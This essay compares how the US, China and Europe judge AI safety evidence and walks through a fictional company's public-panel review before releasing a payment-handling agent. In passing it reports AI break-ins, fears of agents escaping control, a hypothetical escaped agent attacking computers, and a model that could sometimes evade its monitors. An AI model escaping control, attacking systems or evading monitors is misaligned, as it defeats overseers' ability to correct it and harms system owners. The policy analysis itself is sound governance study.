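In *Who Can Change Course?*, a comparison of the United States, China and France, Tran (2026) warns that English-language sources cover Chinese implementation and feedback unevenly. A lack of evidence in those sources therefore doesn't show that nobody in China argues with the experts. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people in the United States, China and Germany for *Negotiating AI(s) futures* and found that views of AI within each country were far from uniform.

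### Civic epistemology without competitive elections

Jasanoff developed the concept of civic epistemology in democracies, where people who doubt the official experts can campaign, sue or vote for someone else. The word "civic" may seem out of place in countries where people cannot do all three.

Chinese citizens do have standards for judging authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites experimental work by Fu, Xu and Zhang on "pure legality", their term for legal form without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Pure legality made policies seem more legitimate to Chinese respondents, even a policy of censoring online speech. Signs of fair treatment, such as being heard and meeting neutral officials, had a larger effect. Some respondents may have been guarded about censorship, but that would probably have affected their answers whether or not the policy followed legal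 forms, so it does not easily explain the effect of legality.

The concept therefore fits China in part. Researchers can use it to study what Chinese officials accept as proof and what makes a decision look proper to the public. It is much less useful for finding out whether the public has accepted a particular safety finding, because people may stay silent out of agreement, indifference or fear. For that purpose it is better to ask, as Tran does, whether evidence of a mistake can reach a body with the power to demand an answer and correct the mistake. Researchers can ask this about any government, elected or not. The answer is unclear for China, and not very reassuring for the White House accord either.

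### Forecasts in Europe, injuries in America

Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, compare the EU and the United States by regulatory style, the characteristic way a government makes and applies rules. They find that the EU tries to anticipate how AI risks will develop and imposes comprehensive rules, which makes it hard to adapt. The United States legislates when a specific risk is clearly present, or one sector at a time. They consider the American approach stricter in practice because it is easier to enforce, and they think states can learn by copying one another's successes.

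Style in this sense affects what counts as evidence. A European regulator asks a company to forecast what its model might do, whereas an American court usually asks what the model did and to whom. A forecast can omit a harm that nobody imagined, and a court may hear about a harm only after the first victims. That delay is tolerable for a faulty hiring system but not for a pandemic. Regulators and courts would each benefit from some of the other's evidence.

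The judgment about strictness may not last. The Commission has had its powers over the most advanced models only since August, and a large fine would make the Act look much more enforceable. If the White House blocks state laws, the American advantage in learning will shrink.

### Testing simpler explanations

An alternative explanation to civic epistemology is that governments protect their own companies. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so strict European rules mainly burden foreign companies, and the European Commission (2026) wants to build up "homegrown AI capabilities". This explains much of the gap between Brussels and Washington, but not why California, home to both OpenAI and Anthropic, regulates large AI developers and is suing one of them.

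Military rivalry gives the United States and China a reason to hide what their models can do. It could also explain why the US government is reluctant to slow its companies down. But it does not explain why China uses filing and expert review while the United States uses auditors and courts.

Existing law explains that point better. The FTC asks about deception because Congress gave it power over deception, and the European Commission asks for risk assessments because the AI Act requires them. Again, though, law is hard to separate from civic epistemology. No statute dictated the accord's form, so the White House could have asked for public hearings. It chose company audits instead, which suggests that it cared more about not slowing the companies down than about law or custom.

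A survey by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, allows a more direct test. In December 2025 they questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The researchers separately varied whether the proposals put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let them work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

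Overall, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that favored innovation. The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. People in every country chose safety more often, though in China the difference could have been due to chance. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese all preferred government to company control, while Brazilians slightly preferred company control.

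These publics disagree less than their governments do, which suggests that not every country's rules reflect what its public expects. Lundgren and Tallberg find that American policy is the furthest from what people want, including Americans. This weakens the argument that American policy matches public expectations because Americans trust business more than the state.

The survey asked what kind of rules people wanted, not whose evidence they would believe, so it does not refute Jasanoff. It also predates the accord and the summer's break-ins. A better test would show people in each country the same safety finding, attribute it to a company auditor, a government laboratory or a court, and measure how many believed it. Until someone runs that test, civic epistemology looks most useful for explaining how an argument proceeds once it reaches a court or committee, while interests and existing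 law seem to better explain which arguments get that far.

### Why a safety finding may not travel

Abiri would expect the source of such a finding to matter. He argues that a well-behaved AI system can still lack legitimacy, by which he means people's belief that whoever controls it does so rightfully. He wants governments to make AI rules in institutions people already recognize, give reasons in forms people are used to, and offer impartial review of decisions. The idea of giving reasons in familiar forms draws directly on Jasanoff.

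Abiri's argument is plausible, but it rests on legal theory and on research about other institutions. He does not test whether people believe an AI safety finding more when it is presented in a familiar form. People might also trust a finding because of its form rather than its evidence. For example, Britons trusted a minister who appeared with a beefburger, but the beef was not safe. Abiri himself warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which companies adopt impressive procedures that change nothing.

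If an auditor working under the accord concluded that an American company's new model was safe enough to run experiments without supervision, California's attorney general would want to know who paid the auditor. The AI Office would ask for the underlying documents, and the British institute would want to attack the safeguards itself. A Chinese ministry would probably want a review by experts it had chosen. Each of them could reject the finding even if it thought the auditor was honest.

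Findings of danger seem to spread between countries more easily. In a paper on cybersecurity, the Council of the EU cites research by Britain's institute suggesting that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete alone has been doubling over months rather than years. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* ("Two American AI companies face formal EU investigation", 2026) repeats a Chinese state television report that the summer's break-ins had raised fears of AI escaping control.

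There is a good reason for this difference. A model that breaks into a computer once has shown that it can, and the computer's owner can confirm it. But a finding of safety depends on how hard someone looked for problems, which outsiders have to take on trust. A less flattering reason is that governments have an obvious use for evidence that a rival's products are dangerous.

A company that wants its safety findings accepted abroad could let foreign testers choose some of the tests and watch them run. It could also report its measurements separately from its judgments about acceptable risk, since another country might accept the measurements but reject the judgments. This would be expensive, and foreign testers could not see everything, because no company will show a rival country exactly how its model breaks into computers.

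### Expert reports and talks between Washington and Beijing

The *International AI Safety Report* summarizes the evidence without recommending policies. This may help scientists agree, but Jasanoff treats persuading the public as a different task. Abiri similarly argues that "principles can travel where forms cannot", so a report in one format is unlikely to convince everybody.

National bodies could examine the same report in their own way. The EU has a head start, since the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, sits on its scientific panel along with two Americans, two Britons and a Chinese national. A congressional committee could question the writers in public, and Chinese officials could organize an expert review. Some governments would drop findings they disliked, so it would help to publish the national versions side by side.

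Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China, in its account of the talks, said AI should stay "always under human control". Neither phrase specifies what would count as proof of control. An American official might accept proof that a company's engineers can switch a model off, while a Chinese official might require proof that the state can.

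Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, conclude that the countries' different stories about themselves hinder broad agreements, and recommend looking for narrow technical subjects on which both sides need the same thing. The AI incident channel that the US announced after an earlier summit in September is a promising example. If one side warns that an agent has escaped and is attacking certain computers, the other can check the warning without having to trust American auditors or Chinese ministries.

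Assurances about safety are much harder to exchange. Technicians from both countries could agree on a test before either side knew the results, and each country could then run it on its own models. But neither would know whether the other had tested its most powerful model or a less powerful one.

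## One model release assessed with the four questions

Jasanoff's 2003 essay contains no worked case, and the one below is fictional, including every figure and every estimate of time and staff. Tern, an AI company, wants to release a stronger agent in eight weeks. The agent can work alone for days, answering a customer's email, running code and paying bills from the customer's bank account.

Tern has few precedents to copy. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) maps 131 participatory AI projects. People helped define the problem in 85 of them, but only 33 record participation at deployment, and only nine record it in model development.

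### The usual assessment

Tern first does roughly what OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes. It tests the agent for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the scores suggest the agent has crossed a threshold, experts attack its safeguards and look for further evidence. OpenAI calls the verdict a "holistic judgment". Staff add safeguards until they consider the remaining risk acceptable, then write down their reasoning and foreseeable conditions under which it would fail.

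Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders decide whether to approve an internal group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. These rules may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way.

Tern's experts judge the risk of catastrophe to be low. Anthropic also rated the alignment risk of its model Claude Fable 5.1 "low", after recent incidents made it less sure of its earlier rating of "very low". Tern also limits access to the agent's hacking skills to a few vetted security firms. Real companies have taken similar steps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delaying parts of a model's development and release by several weeks, and a plan to give a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities first.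 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners.

The usual assessment can therefore slow or narrow a release even without Jasanoff's four questions. But OpenAI's framework covers severe harms, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and the harm from an agent paying the wrong bill is far below that level. Tern's product team would work on preventing mistaken payments, but it might not ask the people who lose money what they need.

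### Eight weeks and 400 days of work

A public panel is the slowest part of the new assessment. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė studied such panels for the OECD. Among panels with known preparation times, 98 percent needed at least five weeks before the first meeting, and 48 percent needed 12 or more. A citizens' jury then lasted 4.1 days on average, spread over five weeks. *Leaving Lockdown Public Debate* (2020) describes a British project on contact-tracing apps that was designed to be fast but still took ten weeks from idea to findings, although its 28 members spent only about ten hours each.

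Tern can't start recruiting once it has set a release date, so it needs a standing panel. *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* includes this option and suggests a fixed term, for example two years. Suppose an independent trust, paid in advance by Tern, has already chosen 30 people by lot.

On the first day, the trust explains what members can influence. Organizers of a recent citizens' panel on sensing technology concluded in *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) that they needed to be more explicit about this and about what was out of scope. Tern's panel can recommend against release, or recommend changes to who gets the agent, what it may do, how Tern monitors it and who can stop it. The panel cannot change the results of the technical tests.

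| Step | Who does it | Document | Time and people | What Tern must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the purpose? | Two Tern managers, two outside specialists, six panel members | Two-page list of questions | Week 1; 10 people, 20 person-days | Answer each question or publish a reason for leaving it out |
| Who will be hurt? | Four outside researchers, one Tern employee | Register of groups at risk | Weeks 2–5; 5 people, 90 person-days | Change the product for each group or explain why not |
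| Who benefits? | An economist, a researcher, a Tern accountant | One-page table of gains and losses | Weeks 4–5; 3 people, 30 person-days | Publish it beside the risk estimate and offer something to groups that only lose |
| How can we know? | Three Tern safety staff, two outside evaluators, an editor | Four-page statement of what nobody knows, with dissents | Weeks 3–5; 6 people, 45 person-days | Set limits that would halt the release and name who watches them |
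| Panel meetings | 30 members, five organizers from the trust | Recommendations, with votes and minority views | Weeks 5–7, including two weekends of meetings; 35 people, 195 person-days | Supply the evidence on time and answer questions |
| Reply | Four Tern managers | Response to each recommendation | Week 8; 4 people, 20 person-days | Accept or refuse each one, with reasons, before release |

This comes to 400 person-days. Excluding the panel members' time, that is about seven people working for eight weeks. The British project paid its members £120 each, or about £12 an hour. At that rate, four seven-hour days for 30 people would cost about £10,000, which is very little for a company that can train such an agent. Mushkani argues that cities should budget for participation and not treat it as a volunteer add-on, and a company has even less excuse not to budget for it.

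The timetable has no slack, so a first attempt would probably overrun. It also puts pressure on the engineers, who must finish the main tests by week 5. In the British project, the number of members who felt poorly informed about the app rose from 9 to 13 out of 24, partly because the government had not published the results of its trial. Too much information would also be a problem. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* reports that Anthropic's safety document for those models is 319 pages long, and few panel members would read it.

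### What the four steps find

Tern's managers arrive with one question, whether the agent is safe to release. A panel member asks why it needs access to bank accounts. The managers reply that its purpose is to save office workers' time, but an agent that handled only email and scheduling would save much of that time without making payments. A specialist asks whether Tern's own researchers should immediately start using the agent to build its successor. The group adds both questions to its list. It leaves out whether AI should replace office workers in general, because one company's release cannot settle that, and records the reason.

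To find out who could be hurt, the researchers interview 40 people and run two surveys. They adapt a method from *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), in which ordinary people read short stories about harms from AI in the news media. Each reader proposed who should act and what they should do. Merging similar ideas left 228 proposals, which a second group rated. A language model then condensed the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers, and an expert checked them.

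The method is quick, but its designers filtered the results. One of them replaced three of the ten highest-scoring harms, including changes to people's jobs, with others that seemed easier to address through policy. That was reasonable for their purpose. At Tern, the same kind of filter could remove the harms hardest for the company to fix, so its researchers publish any harms they drop.

Tern learns from the interviews that it had overlooked two groups. The first is customers who keep so little in the bank that one mistaken payment could make them miss the rent. The second is people who never chose the agent but will get its emails and may struggle to reach a human. The table of gains and losses shows that this second group gains almost nothing, while Tern gains most from releasing on schedule. Tern therefore offers a human contact to anyone who gets a message from the agent.

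Tern can partly base its statement of what nobody knows on real disclosures. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI admitted that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Tern also has to state what it will do if its own monitoring fails.

### Where the panel and the experts disagree

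In 60,000 test payments, the agent paid the wrong person or the wrong amount three times, or once in 20,000. Tern expects two million payments a week, so about 100 a week would go wrong at that rate. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true weekly figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 290.

The experts find this acceptable because office staff make more mistakes and Tern refunds its customers within ten days. Of the 30 panel members, 21 disagree. They accept the experts' figure for the error rate, but point out that someone with $300 in the bank can't wait ten days. They want customers to approve every payment.

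Tern could follow the experts and rely on refunds. This is the most convenient choice for most customers, but people with the least money would still bear the worst of the harm.

It could also adopt the panel's rule. Between the panel's two weekends, Tern tests the rule with volunteers, who soon stop reading the requests and catch only 40 percent of the errors it planted. At that rate, the rule would prevent 40 wrong payments a week but would require two million interruptions, or 50,000 for each error caught.

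Under a narrower rule, the agent would ask for approval only when a payment would leave less than $500 in the account. If 5 percent of payments would do so, customers would check 100,000 a week, of which about five would be wrong. Suppose customers read more carefully because the agent asks less often, and catch four of the five. That is 25,000 interruptions for each error caught, half as many as before, and these errors are the most likely to leave a customer unable to pay rent. But the 80 percent catch rate is a guess that Tern would have to check after release.

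Finally, Tern could release the agent without payments. Nobody would lose money, but customers would go without a useful feature, and Tern would learn nothing about how people use it.

On the second weekend, 24 members vote for the narrower rule, provided that Tern pays refunds within a day. The other six still want no payments, and the trust publishes their reasons. Tern accepts the majority's recommendation.

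This disagreement was fairly easy to settle because the errors are common enough to count and Tern can give the money back. If the panel had refused to accept a small chance of the agent escaping control, a trial between two weekends would not have helped.

### What changes and what stays the same

| Part of the decision | After the usual assessment | After the four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical tests | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | The same tests and thresholds |
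| Scope | All customers and Tern's own researchers; hacking skills only for vetted firms | The same customers and limits on hacking, but use in Tern's research needs a separate decision |
| Conditions of release | Filters; refunds within ten days | Filters; approval for payments that leave less than $500; refunds within a day; a human contact |
| Monitoring | Tern checks the agent's reasoning and actions | Tern also publishes monthly counts of wrong payments and of complaints, including from people who aren't customers |
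| Who can stop it | Tern's leaders | Tern's leaders; the trust's evaluator can also suspend payments for 14 days if errors pass 300 a week |

The tests stay the same because specialists are better at designing them. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a checklist that rules out public deliberation on questions that are purely technical, already decided, or in need of an immediate response. Because the tests stay the same, the new assessment inherits any mistake in them. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, 30 citizens working from a summary of the results would probably miss it too.

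### How the World Internet Conference would grade it

In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a team led by Zeng Yi in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in Cambridge assessed how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of frontier AI. One of its 22 indicators covers public participation and education. Researchers answer five yes-or-no questions about a country, then give it the highest tier whose conditions it meets:

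| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A public consultation on AI policy since 2024, a published summary of comments or of how officials handled them, official advice on risks, a national education program, and a complaints channel |
| A | A consultation, plus either the published response or the complaints channel |
| B | A consultation, plus advice on risks or an education program |
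| C | A consultation, advice on risks or an education program |
| D | None of the three things that would qualify for C |

Nearly 40 percent of the countries reached S or A, based on evidence up to August 31, 2026. The conditions don't cover whether a consultation changed anything.

The tiers are for countries, but a company could easily adopt them. Suppose a rival of Tern's has already decided the terms of its release. It invites comments for a week, then publishes a summary in which it thanks everyone. It also puts up a page of safety tips, a free online course and a complaints form. Three employees could do this in two weeks, and the company would reach the top tier without changing any of its decisions. Tern, which changed four parts of its release, would get only an A because it ran no education program.

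The World Internet Conference team might fairly reply that it set out to measure whether countries have the basic channels, and it warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. But it does look for effects when it assesses how governments manage their own use of AI. The top tier requires public records showing that officials adopted inspectors' recommendations or corrected the problems. A similar condition for participation would require a list of the decisions that changed and a reason for each refusal.

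Companies could cheat on that condition too, by putting something reckless in the first plan so they can drop it later. An outsider might notice that the plan was much bolder than the company's previous releases.

### How the exercise could go wrong

The most likely failure is probably box-ticking, where Tern produces every document in the timetable and still releases exactly what it first planned. The clearest sign is that nobody can trace any change to a particular comment. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) finds this gap in a project that used community workshops to help develop an image generator. The project's records explain how the team used people's labels for training and testing, but do not connect any feedback to a specific change. Tern can avoid this by numbering the recommendations and recording what happened to each, though this won't help much if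 it has booked the launch advertising before the panel meets.

Rivals or opponents could also use the process to cause delay. A competitor might pay for a campaign demanding one more study of Tern's agent while releasing its own agent. Signs of this are that people ask for more time without saying what result would change their minds, or that a competitor refuses to accept the same wait.

Some delays are worthwhile, though. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, dealt with experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The mayor held a hearing in June 1976, and a local board met twice a week that autumn. The experiments faced a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. In February 1977, about eight months after the hearing, the city passed rules that added regular inspections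 and a biohazards committee to the federal ones. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry, which the essay attributes partly to the trust the process built. The industry might have grown there anyway because Harvard and MIT are in the city, but the delay evidently did not drive it out.

Tern discourages stalling by announcing a default at the start. If the panel and the company have not agreed by the end of week 8, the agent launches without payments, so neither side can get everything it wants by waiting. For a model that might cause a catastrophe, the default should be no release.

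The company might also choose the panel, openly or through the organizers it hires. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė warn that panels picked by officials do not mirror the population. Choosing the speakers can influence a panel just as effectively, and members had a right to request information or invite speakers in only 35 percent of the cases the two researchers studied. A suspicious reader can check whether the trust has published how many people it invited, how it drew the final 30 and who picked the experts. Near-unanimous votes for the company's plan across releases would be another sign of company influence.

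A sponsor can influence even a panel it did not choose, by closing it down after an unwelcome answer. According to *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave*, South Australia has held no citizens' jury since one considered a nuclear waste facility. Tern should therefore pay for the full two years before the first meeting and give up any right to a refund.
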